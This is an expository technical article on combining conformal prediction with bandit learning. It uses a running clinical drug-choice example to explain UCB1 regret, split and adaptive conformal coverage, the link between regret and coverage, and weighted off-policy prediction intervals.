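# Conformal prediction in bandit decision-making: coverage, regret and the avoidance of harmful actions

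## What are conformal prediction and bandit learning, and why combine them?

In bandit learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only what that option returned. Conformal prediction puts a range around a prediction so that the range contains the true outcome at a rate the user sets beforehand. Studies that combine the two use these ranges to guide the learner's choices or to describe the likely results of those choices.

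A clinic might have three drugs for the same condition. Patients arrive one at a time, and the doctor gives each of them one drug and later scores how well they did from 0 to 1. The doctor never learns how the same patient would have done on the other two drugs. Each drug is an *arm* (named after the arm of a slot machine) or action, the score is the *reward*, and whatever the doctor knows about the patient beforehand, such as age or blood pressure, is the *context*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each arm in each context, and it may use everything recorded so far. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) describes one round in three steps: a context x arrives, the policy picks action a with probability π(a | x), and an outcome y follows from a distribution P(y | x, a) that the learner does not know. The simplest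 version of the problem leaves out the context and so does not distinguish between patients.

### Regret and the UCB1 rule

Suppose the three drugs have mean rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which the doctor does not know. Giving a patient the second drug instead of the best one lowers the expected reward by 0.1, and giving the third lowers it by 0.3. These differences are the *gaps*, written Δ. *Cumulative regret* is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the policy chooses that arm. If 100 patients out of 1,000 get the second drug and 50 get the third, the regret is 10 + 15 = 25. With contexts, regret is usually measured against the best policy, which may choose different drugs for different patients.

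*Simple regret* is the loss per round from the policy the clinic recommends when the learning phase ends. It excludes losses during that phase. A clinic that recommends the second drug has a simple regret of 0.1, however many patients got the third one during the trial. A trial that aims only for low simple regret can therefore give poor drugs to more patients.

Always giving the drug with the best average so far is a bad way to limit cumulative regret. If the best drug fails its first patient, the doctor may never try it again, and the loss then grows in proportion to the number of patients, so some exploration is necessary. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild conditions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) gave a simple rule, UCB1 (for "upper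 confidence bound"), that achieves logarithmic growth after any number of rounds, for any rewards between 0 and 1.

UCB1 plays each arm once. After that, with t plays behind it, the rule computes for each arm

average reward of the arm + √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times the learner has played that arm, and picks the arm with the highest total. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 1,000 plays, an arm with 10 pulls has a bonus of about 1.18, one with 100 pulls has 0.37, and one with 500 has 0.17. So an arm can win a round because its average is high or because the learner knows little about it, and the literature calls this optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the learner neglects an arm for a long time, ln t keeps rising while N stands still, and eventually the arm gets another try.

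The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by c or more is at most e^(−2nc²). Setting c to the bonus, √(2 ln t / n), makes this bound e^(−4 ln t) = t⁻⁴. The average plus the bonus is therefore above the true mean with probability at least 1 − t⁻⁴.

Why does this give logarithmic regret? Auer and colleagues argue as follows. UCB1 can pick a worse arm only if that arm's total is at least the best arm's total, and this requires at least one of three things:

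- the best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its own bonus;
- the worse arm's average is above its true mean by at least its own bonus;
- the worse arm's bonus is still larger than half the gap Δ.

Once the worse arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² pulls, where T is the total number of rounds, its bonus is at most Δ/2, and the algorithm pulls it again only if an arm's average is unusually far from its true mean. The number of pulls depends on the rewards, because an arm that starts badly gets fewer pulls, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to an average over such a random number. The proof therefore adds up the probability of such a deviation over every possible pair of pull counts. At time t there are at most t² pairs, each with probability at most 2t⁻⁴, so the total for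 that round is at most 2t⁻², which sums over all t to π²/3. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

For the third drug, with its gap of 0.3, this comes to about 823 patients out of 10,000 and about 1,028 out of 100,000. Ten times as many patients adds only about 200 bad prescriptions. But this assumes that the gap stays fixed as T grows. With a gap of 0.05, the same formula allows more than 29,000 pulls in 10,000 rounds, so it sets no limit. *Conformal Bandits* (Cuonzo and Deliu, manuscript dated August 2026) starts from this problem. Telling two arms apart takes roughly 1/Δ² samples of each, so the hardest gaps are near 1/√T. In the paper's example with three arms and 2,000 rounds, the regret of UCB1 grows about linearly.

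They also observe that the number of pulls is the only part of the data that affects the bonus. If two drugs have been tried equally often, one that gives every patient a reward of almost exactly 0.7 gets the same bonus as one that cures some patients and does nothing for the rest. A doctor would want to know the difference. Taufiq and colleagues similarly criticize methods that evaluate a policy only by its expected outcome, because an expectation does not show how much outcomes vary, and this variation matters most when safety is important. Conformal prediction describes the variation without assuming a form for the distribution of rewards.

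### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is *split* conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it in four steps. Here, n is the number of calibration points.

1. Fit. Divide the past data in two and fit any predictive model f on one part.
2. Score. For each of the n points in the other part, the calibration set, compute a *nonconformity score*, a number that is large when the outcome fits the prediction badly. The usual choice for numerical outcomes is the absolute residual |y − f(x)|.
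3. Take a threshold. Choose the permitted miss rate α, sort the scores, and let q be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest. The brackets mean "round up".
4. Form the set. For a new x, return every y whose score would be at most q. With absolute residuals this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

For example, let the nine calibration residuals be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and let α be 0.2. Then (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest residual, 0.8. If the model predicts 3.0 for a new case, the interval is [2.2, 3.8]. With very little data, the required rank can exceed n, in which case q is infinite and the method returns the whole outcome space. At α = 0.2, this happens with three or fewer calibration points.

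The proof that the interval covers the truth at the stated rate is short. Its one assumption is exchangeability, and much of the rest of the subject depends on it. A list of random variables is *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed collection, although these are not independent.

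Suppose that the n calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, and that the model was fitted on separate data. The score is then the same fixed function for all n+1 points, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which means that its rank among all n+1 scores is at most k. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is rounded up. In the example it is exactly 8/10. Ties can raise coverage but never push it below the target. Without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

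The coverage guarantee holds even if f is a bad model, but the intervals will be wide because the residuals are large. The guarantee does depend on splitting the data. Residuals on the data used for fitting tend to be too small, because the model has adapted to those points, so intervals based on them would miss the true outcome too often.

### A range for the mean and a range for the next reward

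The bonus in UCB1 produces a *confidence interval* around an estimate, which is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as a drug's mean reward. The threshold q produces a *prediction interval*, which is a range for one future outcome, such as the next patient's score. More data makes the estimate of the mean more precise but does not reduce the variation between patients.

Suppose a drug's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fitted model predicts the true mean, 0.5. The table compares the half-width of an 80% confidence interval for the mean with the average half-width of an 80% split conformal interval. The confidence interval's half-width is √(ln(2/0.2) / 2n), from the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality.

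| Observations n | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for one reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | ±0.358 | ±0.400 |
| 99 | ±0.108 | ±0.400 |
| 999 | ±0.034 | ±0.400 |
| 9,999 | ±0.011 | ±0.400 |

The confidence interval shrinks like 1/√n, while the prediction interval continues to extend 0.4 on each side of the middle, because four fifths of the rewards lie in that range. At n = 999, using the confidence interval to forecast the next patient's reward would be right about 7% of the time. The opposite mistake, using the prediction interval as the exploration bonus, reduces reward because the bonus never shrinks and the learner has no reason to stop trying a bad arm.

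Confidence intervals need stronger assumptions, though. Angelopoulos and colleagues restate a classical theorem of Bahadur and Savage, by which no method can give a confidence interval of finite expected length for the mean of every distribution on an unbounded scale. UCB1 therefore needs some restriction on rewards, such as its assumption that they lie between 0 and 1, while split conformal prediction needs no such limit. A related problem arises when the context varies continuously and nothing limits how abruptly the mean reward may change with it. Any valid confidence interval for the mean at a new context must then also cover the next outcome at the same rate, and its width cannot go to zero. When there are only a few contexts or the mean changes smoothly, the confidence interval is narrower than the prediction interval, as usual.

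### What the coverage probability averages over

The 80% in the example is *marginal* coverage, which is an average over everything random, including which nine calibration points the clinic happened to collect. But a clinic calibrates once and uses the result on many patients, so its own long-run coverage may be higher or lower than 80%.

For independent, identically distributed data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of that rate over possible calibration sets. When (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). For nine points and α = 0.2, this is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. Roughly one clinic in five would get an interval that covers fewer than 70% of its future patients. With 999 calibration points, the standard deviation drops to about 0.013, so such a large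 shortfall is unlikely.

A stricter guarantee, called *PAC coverage* (for "probably approximately correct"), adds a second tolerance, δ. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the resulting rule must cover at least a share 1−α of future outcomes. To meet this requirement, the rule uses a higher-ranked score as its threshold. Nine calibration points are too few for 80% coverage with δ = 0.1. Even a threshold set at the largest score covers less than 80% of outcomes if all nine scores land in the lowest 80% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Eleven points would be enough, since 0.8¹¹ is about 9%. This guarantee requires the data to be independent, not just exchangeable.

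Marginal coverage also averages over contexts. If half the patients are young and half are old, an 80% guarantee is compatible with 95% coverage among the young and 65% among the old. With a handful of groups, the clinic can calibrate each group separately. But for continuous contexts, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees coverage at every context, for every distribution, must return intervals of infinite expected length.

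### Propensities and feedback

In a bandit problem, the policy's choices determine which outcomes we observe, so any later inference depends on the probabilities of those choices. The *propensity* of an action is the policy's probability of choosing it, given the context and the history. *Positivity* means that every action has a propensity above some fixed minimum. If the doctor gives the third drug to at least 5% of patients of every kind, we can eventually learn from the records how each kind of patient does on it.

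UCB1 violates positivity because, apart from ties, it picks its arm deterministically, so every propensity is 0 or 1. Cuonzo and Deliu describe the common fix, which is to clip the probabilities away from 0 and 1, and they cite evidence that clipping makes real differences between arms easier to detect. However, clipping increases regret. A 5% minimum probability for a drug with a gap of 0.3 adds 0.015 to the regret for every patient, or 1,500 over 100,000 patients, whereas the UCB1 bound for the same drug is about 308. With fixed gaps, logarithmic regret requires a policy to stop choosing worse arms almost entirely, so no policy can have both logarithmic regret and positivity. Auer and colleagues achieve logarithmic regret with a randomised policy by letting the exploration probability fall in proportion to 1/t, but this probability falls to zero, so it has no fixed minimum either. Their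 policy also requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best to be known in advance.

How much a learner sees after each round varies from problem to problem, and the later guarantees depend on it heavily.

| Feedback | What the learner sees after a round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The true outcome or label, whatever the learner chose | A forecaster gives a range for tomorrow's temperature and then reads the thermometer |
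| Semi-bandit | The true label if the prediction set contains it; otherwise only that the set missed | A shop shows five products; the customer buys the one she wanted or leaves |
| Bandit | Only the result of the chosen action or set | The doctor gives one drug and sees how that patient does on it |

Standard conformal prediction belongs in the top row because it needs the true outcome for every calibration point, whereas the clinic is in the bottom row.

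### Two difficulties

A learner's choices determine which data it collects. The clinic's residuals for the third drug come only from patients to whom the policy chose to give it, based on earlier results. As Taufiq and colleagues stress, changing the policy also changes the distribution of outcomes among patients with the same context, even if the drugs work exactly as before. The analysis of UCB1 remains valid under adaptive choice because it allows for every possible pull count and requires only that an arm's expected reward stay the same whatever the arm has returned so far. The rank argument is less flexible because it requires the new point to be exchangeable with the calibration points. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that the possible loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of the data changes when the new point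 is swapped with an old one. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens the sets after a miss and narrows them after a hit, does not need exchangeability but guarantees only long-run average coverage.

The other difficulty would remain even with perfect calibration, because coverage and reward are different goals. Suppose the clinic gives every patient the third drug and calibrates a conformal interval on the results. If the patients are exchangeable, the interval is valid at the 80% level and may be narrow, but the clinic still loses 0.3 per patient for as long as it keeps giving that drug.

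## What does long-run coverage promise, and does low regret imply it?

If a clinic's patients change over the years, its data are no longer exchangeable. Online methods for such data aim for *long-run coverage*, which means that a share 1−α of the sets in the rounds played so far should have contained the outcome. Unless stated otherwise, the results below assume full feedback, as when a clinic gives every patient the same drug and records every score.

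### Adaptive conformal inference

The best-known online method is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The target miss rate α stays fixed, but in round t the method builds its conformal set with an adjusted rate α_t. After seeing the outcome, it updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a positive step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a hit raises α_t by 0.005, which narrows the next set a little. A miss lowers it by 0.045, which widens the next set. One miss cancels nine hits, so α_t can stay within a fixed range only if about one round in ten is a miss.

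α_t stays between −γ and 1+γ. When α_t is negative, the method returns the set of all possible outcomes, which cannot miss, so α_t increases in the next round. Each update changes α_t by less than γ, so it never falls below −γ. When α_t is above 1, the method returns the empty set, which always misses, so by the same argument α_t never rises above 1+γ.

The coverage bound follows by adding up the updates from round 1 to round T. The intermediate values cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

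α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Because α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1+γ, the gap between realised and target coverage is at most

(max{α_1, 1−α_1} + γ) / (γT).

For α = α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the clinic will see between 81 and 119 misses in 1,000 rounds. The argument doesn't use probability. It holds for any prediction model and every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the set.

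In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step of 0.005, for which the bound is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and still 0.036 after 5,000. When they predicted the daily volatility of stocks with a 90% target, coverage was closer to the target than the bound guarantees. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a 10% rate. With α_t held at 0.1, the same model failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. They feature four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, but ACI performed well on all 12 they examined.

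### What the bound leaves out

The bound gets tighter as the step size grows, which should make us suspicious. With γ = 10 and again α = α_1 = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 0.001. In the first round the clinic gets a normal conformal set. If this set covers the outcome, α_2 is 1.1 and the next set is empty, which is a miss. α_3 is then −7.9, and the method returns every possible outcome for eight rounds until α_t is back at 0.1. If the first set misses instead, the method returns every possible outcome for the next nine rounds. Either way, each block of ten rounds has exactly one miss and only one set that depends on the data.

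Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* that the ACI bound can hold even if the prediction sets are either empty or contain every possible outcome in a non-vanishing share of rounds. They also stress that the bound applies only to the outcomes of actions the learner took.

A rule can even meet the target without using the data. In each round, it returns every possible outcome with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise. With a 90% target and 1,000 rounds, its realised coverage is within 0.019 of the target about 95% of the time, which is about the same margin that ACI guarantees with γ = 0.05. But a doctor would learn nothing from these sets, because about nine in ten patients would get the full range from 0 to 1 and the rest would get an empty set.

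Coverage therefore needs a second measure alongside it. One option is the size of the sets. Another is a loss that penalizes thresholds for being too high as well as too low, and regret is defined using such a loss.

### Decaying step sizes

A close relative of ACI adjusts the score threshold q_t directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

The sign is reversed because a higher threshold means a larger set. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lets the step size η_t shrink over time. If the scores lie between 0 and B and the step size never increases, the coverage gap on any sequence is at most (B + η_1)/(η_T T). The table gives this bound for B = 1.

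| Step size | Bound after 1,000 rounds | Bound after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| t^(−0.6) | 0.126 | 0.020 |

Shrinking steps weaken the worst-case guarantee but improve coverage on well-behaved data. Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution, the score function is fixed, and the scores have a continuous distribution with a unique (1−α)-quantile q*. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, as with t^(−0.6), then q_t converges to q* and the coverage of each new set converges to 1−α. The telescoping argument cannot establish this result about individual rounds. The result also holds when the learner keeps retraining the model, as long as the scores stabilize.

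With a fixed step, the threshold cannot converge even on such easy data. For rational α, the same authors prove that it reaches both extremes infinitely often, so coverage is 0% at some times and 100% at others. This happens because of long chance runs of misses and of hits. With a step of 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, 23 misses in a row are enough to push the threshold to the top of the range from any starting point. Such a run is rare in any given month but certain to occur eventually.

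The authors compared a fixed step of 0.05 with a decaying step of t^(−0.6) on a New South Wales electricity demand series and on 45,000 shuffled ImageNet photographs, with a 90% coverage target. Long-run coverage was indistinguishable between the two. They also measured each threshold's coverage on held-out data, where the decaying step was much more stable. Over rolling windows of 1,000 rounds, however, the fixed step looked better. They attribute this to the fixed-step method overcorrecting after a few chance misses by returning an overly wide set, which makes the window average smoother but the individual sets worse.

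A small step size is a disadvantage when the distribution changes suddenly. The paper therefore proves a second bound that allows the learner to raise the step size again. The coverage gap still vanishes if these increases occur in a negligible share of rounds over time and the step size does not decay too quickly.

### Pinball loss and regret

The usual way to score a threshold is the *pinball loss*. If the learner chooses q and the true score turns out to be s, the loss is

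- (1−α)(s − q) if s is at least q;
- α(q − s) if s is below q.

For a 90% target, a threshold that is 0.1 too low has a loss of 0.09, and one that is 0.1 too high has a loss of 0.01. The (1−α)-quantile of the scores minimises the expected loss. The slope of the loss in q is −(1−α) after a miss and α after a hit, so a step against the slope gives the threshold update above. This is *online gradient descent*, a standard algorithm with a well-known regret guarantee.

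Regret here, often called *external regret*, is the learner's total pinball loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. It measures the quality of predictions, not the reward lost by choosing a bad drug. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) instead defines regret as the sum of the coverage gaps in the individual rounds.

ACI-type methods have both a coverage guarantee and a link to regret. In *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, a manuscript dated February 2025, Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth examine whether the coverage guarantee follows from the link to regret.

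For i.i.d. data without contexts, low regret implies coverage. Each score is independent of the threshold, which the learner fixes beforehand. If the score distribution is smooth enough, the expected loss grows at least with the square of the threshold's distance from the right quantile. Low total regret therefore means that most thresholds are close to that quantile, and smoothness also ensures that such thresholds give nearly correct coverage. The resulting coverage error is of order √(regret/T), up to random fluctuation. With regret of order √T, this is T^(−1/4), or 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The telescoping argument gives a faster rate of 1/T for a fixed step.

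Low regret does not imply coverage when the data are adversarial. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with a 50% coverage target in which the true scores alternate between 0.5 and 1. The learner's threshold is always 0.1 too low, so its prediction sets never cover the true outcome.

| Rounds | True score | Learner's threshold | Learner's loss | Loss of the fixed threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
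| Odd | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Even | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

(The paper omits the definition's factor of one half from these losses, which does not affect the comparison.) No fixed threshold does better than 0.75, so after 1,000 rounds the learner's regret is 50 − 125 = −75. Its total loss is lower than that of any fixed threshold, but its coverage is zero. This can also happen with a 90% target. If the learner's thresholds are 0.49 and 0.99, its loss is 0.009 per round, compared with 0.025 for the best fixed threshold, and its coverage is still zero.

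The same problem can occur with i.i.d. data if the learner sees a context. Suppose each patient is equally likely to be young, with a score of 0.5, or old, with a score of 1. A learner that uses a threshold of 0.4 for young patients and 0.9 for old patients reproduces the table. This matters in practice because any method that adjusts its prediction sets to the patient uses thresholds that depend on context.

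Coverage can also be too high. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) recounts an example in which the learner's threshold exceeds the true score by 1/√t in round t. The learner's regret is at most 2α√T, which for α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds is 20, or 0.002 per round. Yet the threshold covers the true score in every round, so the coverage error stays at α no matter how many rounds are played.

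The slopes explain the mismatch. Over T rounds they add up to α × hits − (1−α) × misses, which equals αT minus the number of misses, so the average slope is the amount by which coverage exceeds its target. Correct coverage requires the slopes to cancel. Low regret requires small losses, which a learner can have even if it is always slightly too low and its slopes all have the same sign. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study this cancelling as a goal in its own right, for many losses besides the pinball loss. Ramalingam and colleagues report that cancelling neither implies low external regret nor follows from it. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026), accepted at the Conference on Learning Theory, connects it to an older theory in which a player steers an average payoff vector into a target set.

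Changing what the learner minimises can restore the link between low regret and coverage. The universal-portfolio paper replaces each difference in loss with its linear approximation, the slope times the distance between the learner's threshold and a comparator u. If the slopes do not cancel, some distant u makes the sum of these terms large, so any algorithm that satisfies a suitable bound on the sum for all u is guaranteed coverage. Under semi-bandit feedback, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a loss designed so that sublinear regret gives long-run coverage of at least 1−α.

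### Swap regret

Ramalingam and colleagues keep the pinball loss but require low *swap regret*, which is a stronger condition. Swap regret compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost under the best replacement rule, which substitutes one fixed value for each threshold the learner used, such as "whenever you played 0.4, play 0.5 instead". The learner must therefore have low regret separately on the rounds in which it played 0.4, on those in which it played 0.9, and so on. In the table above, replacing 0.4 by 0.5 and 0.9 by 1 removes the whole loss, so the swap regret after 1,000 rounds is 50, although the external regret is −75.

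The matching notion of coverage is *threshold-calibrated coverage*, which requires coverage close to 1−α among the rounds that share a threshold, for every threshold the learner uses. This excludes the all-or-nothing rule, because its full sets cover 100% of the time and its empty sets 0%. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) gives this reason for requiring threshold-calibrated coverage.

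The two conditions are nearly equivalent. Let the learner choose thresholds from a grid with spacing 1/n, and let N be the number of rounds in which it chose a particular threshold. On those rounds, the coverage error is at most

ρ/2 + ρr/n + √(2 × swap regret / (N a r)).

The constants a, ρ and r describe how evenly the scores are spread. An interval of width at most 1/r contains at most a share ρ of the scores, and an interval of width at least 1/r contains at least a share a. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because if all scores are identical, every threshold covers either all of them or none. The last term vanishes only if N grows faster than the swap regret, so the bound is weak for thresholds that the learner rarely uses. The first two terms do not shrink with time and are small only if the scores are spread out and the grid is fine. Conversely, a threshold-calibrated coverage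 error of ε limits the swap regret per round to ε²ρ/(a²r). Both results allow contexts and adversarial data, and existing algorithms with sublinear swap regret can therefore serve as conformal methods.

### Coverage within groups

A clinic may want 90% coverage among patients over 60 and among diabetics, and some patients belong to both groups. Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to this problem. The method keeps one weight per group, starting at zero, and adds up the weights of a patient's groups to get her threshold. With weights of 0.3 for the over-60s and 0.2 for diabetics, a diabetic aged 70 gets a threshold of 0.5. After a miss, the weights of all her groups rise by η(1−α), and after a hit they fall by ηα.

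After T rounds, the weight for each group therefore equals η times the difference between the number of misses in the group and α times the group's size. Dividing the absolute value of the weight by η times the group's size gives the group's coverage error. This is the same telescoping argument as before, applied to several sums at once.

The theorems concern *follow-the-regularised-leader* algorithms, although the abstract attributes the result to the "follow the perturbed leader" family. Regularised-leader algorithms choose the weights that minimise the linearised past loss plus a penalty that discourages extreme values. A squared penalty gives gradient descent, and an entropy penalty gives the multiplicative-weights algorithm. For the whole family, a group's coverage error is at most the largest component of the penalty's gradient at the current weights, divided by the group's size. So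 the guarantee comes from the form of the algorithm, not from its low regret.

The coverage bound is useful only if the weights do not grow too fast. ACI's single rate stays within a fixed range, but with overlapping groups the authors can prove only that the weights grow no faster than √T. For four groups, a 90% target, η = 1 and 10,000 rounds, their proof gives a coverage error of at most 0.045 for a group of 5,000 patients. For a group of 200, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative. They conjecture that much better bounds hold when each patient is either in a group or not, but they could not prove it. If group membership can be fractional, growth of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case.

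In experiments on stock volatility, airfoil noise and census incomes, the weights stayed small and group coverage converged quickly. The experiments also included MVP, which Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. MVP converged more slowly than the new method and did not fully reach the target for some small groups. But MVP is also designed for threshold-calibrated coverage, which the new method does not guarantee, and the comparison concerns only group coverage.

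The new method generally converged fastest with a step size of η = 1. With one group and scores between 0 and 1, a single miss then raises the threshold by 0.9, almost the entire range. Part of the fast convergence may be the overcorrection that Angelopoulos and colleagues warn about. A constant step size also makes the regret guarantee of gradient descent vacuous, since that guarantee is best at η = 1/√T.

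### How small can the sets be?

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies the size of the prediction sets directly. Each day the learner announces an interval within [0, 1] and then sees one number. The benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that would have covered a share 1−α of the whole sequence. Because that interval could be arbitrarily short, intervals narrower than a minimum width w count as having width w.

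For exchangeable sequences, the learner can have both coverage and short intervals. On day t, it uses the shortest interval whose miss rate so far is at most α plus a slack of order √(log T / t), and it keeps that interval until the miss rate exceeds this limit. The expected length of the longest interval is at most that of the benchmark plus 1/T², and expected coverage falls short of 1−α by at most order √(log T / T), which is about the shortfall that sampling error alone would cause.

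For arbitrary sequences, this is impossible. Let the target be 50% and consider two sequences whose first halves look the same, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. In the second half, one sequence expands to the range from 0 to 1 and the other shrinks to the range from 0 to 0.000001. The best fixed interval has length at most 0.001 for the expanding sequence and at most 0.000001 for the shrinking one. The learner cannot distinguish the two sequences during the first half. If it covers many values then, its intervals are far too long for the shrinking sequence. If it waits, it must cover many values in the second half, which requires very long intervals on the expanding sequence. Srinivas shows that a learner with 50% coverage must be at least 125 times worse than the benchmark on one of the two.

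The learner can still keep its intervals short if it accepts more misses. For arbitrary sequences, the proposed algorithm keeps an interval until that interval has missed more than αT values in total. It then takes the shortest interval that has missed at most αT values so far and stretches it by a factor μ > 3 around its centre. After an initial period of about 2αT days, any two intervals with at most αT misses must overlap, so a replacement that extends beyond the old stretched interval must be much longer. With μ = 5, the length at least doubles each time, so starting from w = 0.001, this can happen only about ten times before the interval fills the whole range.

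No interval is then more than five times as long as the benchmark (or as w, if that is larger), but the constants in the proof allow roughly 13αT misses. With α = 0.01, the learner might miss 13% of the values, and with α = 0.1 the bound exceeds T and so guarantees nothing. Srinivas also proves that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can do fundamentally better. If an algorithm's longest interval is within a factor μ of the benchmark on every sequence, then on some sequence it must miss at least a constant times αT log(1/w)/log μ values, or a constant share of all values if that is smaller. A method such as ACI, whose coverage approaches 1−α on every sequence, must in the worst case use intervals far longer than the benchmark.

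In ordinary online learning, the best regret bounds for arbitrary data are essentially the same as for i.i.d. data. Here, guarding against arbitrary data weakens the achievable guarantee even when the data are i.i.d. For α below 1/4, any algorithm whose average length is within a factor μ of the benchmark on every sequence must exceed αT misses on some i.i.d. sequence, by a factor of the order of log(1/w)/log μ or log(1/α), whichever is smaller.

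## What can past decisions tell us about the outcomes of a new policy?

A clinic that has prescribed drugs under one policy for years may want to know how patients would do under another before it switches. Testing the new policy on patients can be expensive or unethical, so the clinic uses its past records, each of which holds a patient's context, the drug the doctor chose and the outcome. Using such records to predict how a new policy would perform is called *off-policy evaluation*. The policy that generated the records is the *behaviour policy*, written π_b, and the proposed one is the *target policy*, π_e. Most methods estimate only the target policy's average outcome, but conformal off-policy prediction gives a range for the outcome of a single future patient.

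A new policy can greatly change the risk to patients without changing their average outcome. Suppose the clinic has a steady drug and an erratic drug. Both have a mean outcome of 0.5, and outcomes are equally likely to fall above or below it, but the erratic drug's outcomes are usually further from the mean. The old policy gives the steady drug to 80% of patients, and the new policy gives it to 20%.

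| Distance of outcome from 0.5 | Steady drug | Erratic drug | Old policy | New policy | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 36% | 24% | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 4% | 16% | 4 |

Both policies have an average outcome of 0.5, but 28% of patients have an outcome of 0.2 or lower under the new policy, compared with 7% under the old one.

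Ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on the old policy's records, can miss its target coverage under a new policy. Suppose 100 calibration records match the old policy's shares exactly, and the score is the distance from 0.5. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 81st smallest score, 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7. This interval covers 86% of patients under the old policy but only 44% under the new one.

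### Weighting the records

A new policy changes neither the patients nor the drugs, only how often each drug is behind an outcome. For patients with context x, outcomes follow the mixture

P^π(y | x) = Σ_a π(a | x) P(y | x, a),

and a different π gives a different mixture. The joint distribution of context and outcome therefore shifts, and the old records are no longer exchangeable with a patient treated under the new policy. Taufiq and colleagues correct for this with the weight

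w(x, y) = P^{π_e}(y | x) / P^{π_b}(y | x),

which is large for outcomes that the new policy makes more common. The last column of the table gives these weights for the two drugs.

With these weights, the rank argument behind split conformal prediction still works. Suppose we see all n+1 points, the n records and the new patient, without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. When the policy changes, the joint density is the old policy's density for all n+1 points, multiplied by w at the new point. The probability that a given point is the new one is therefore proportional to its weight, so the threshold should be a weighted quantile of the scores. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 for changes in the distribution of contexts, and Taufiq and colleagues later applied it to changes of policy.

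1. Split the records. Use one part to fit the score function and estimate the weights.
2. Compute the score and the weight of each record in the other part, the calibration set.
3. For a new patient with context x, pick a candidate outcome y. Add one more point with weight w(x, y) and an infinite score, which stands for the patient's unknown score.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, and find the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1−α.
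5. Keep y in the prediction set if its own score is at most this threshold.

Steps 3 to 5 run once for each candidate y, because the extra point's weight depends on y. Taufiq and colleagues used a grid of 100 candidate values in their experiments with continuous outcomes.

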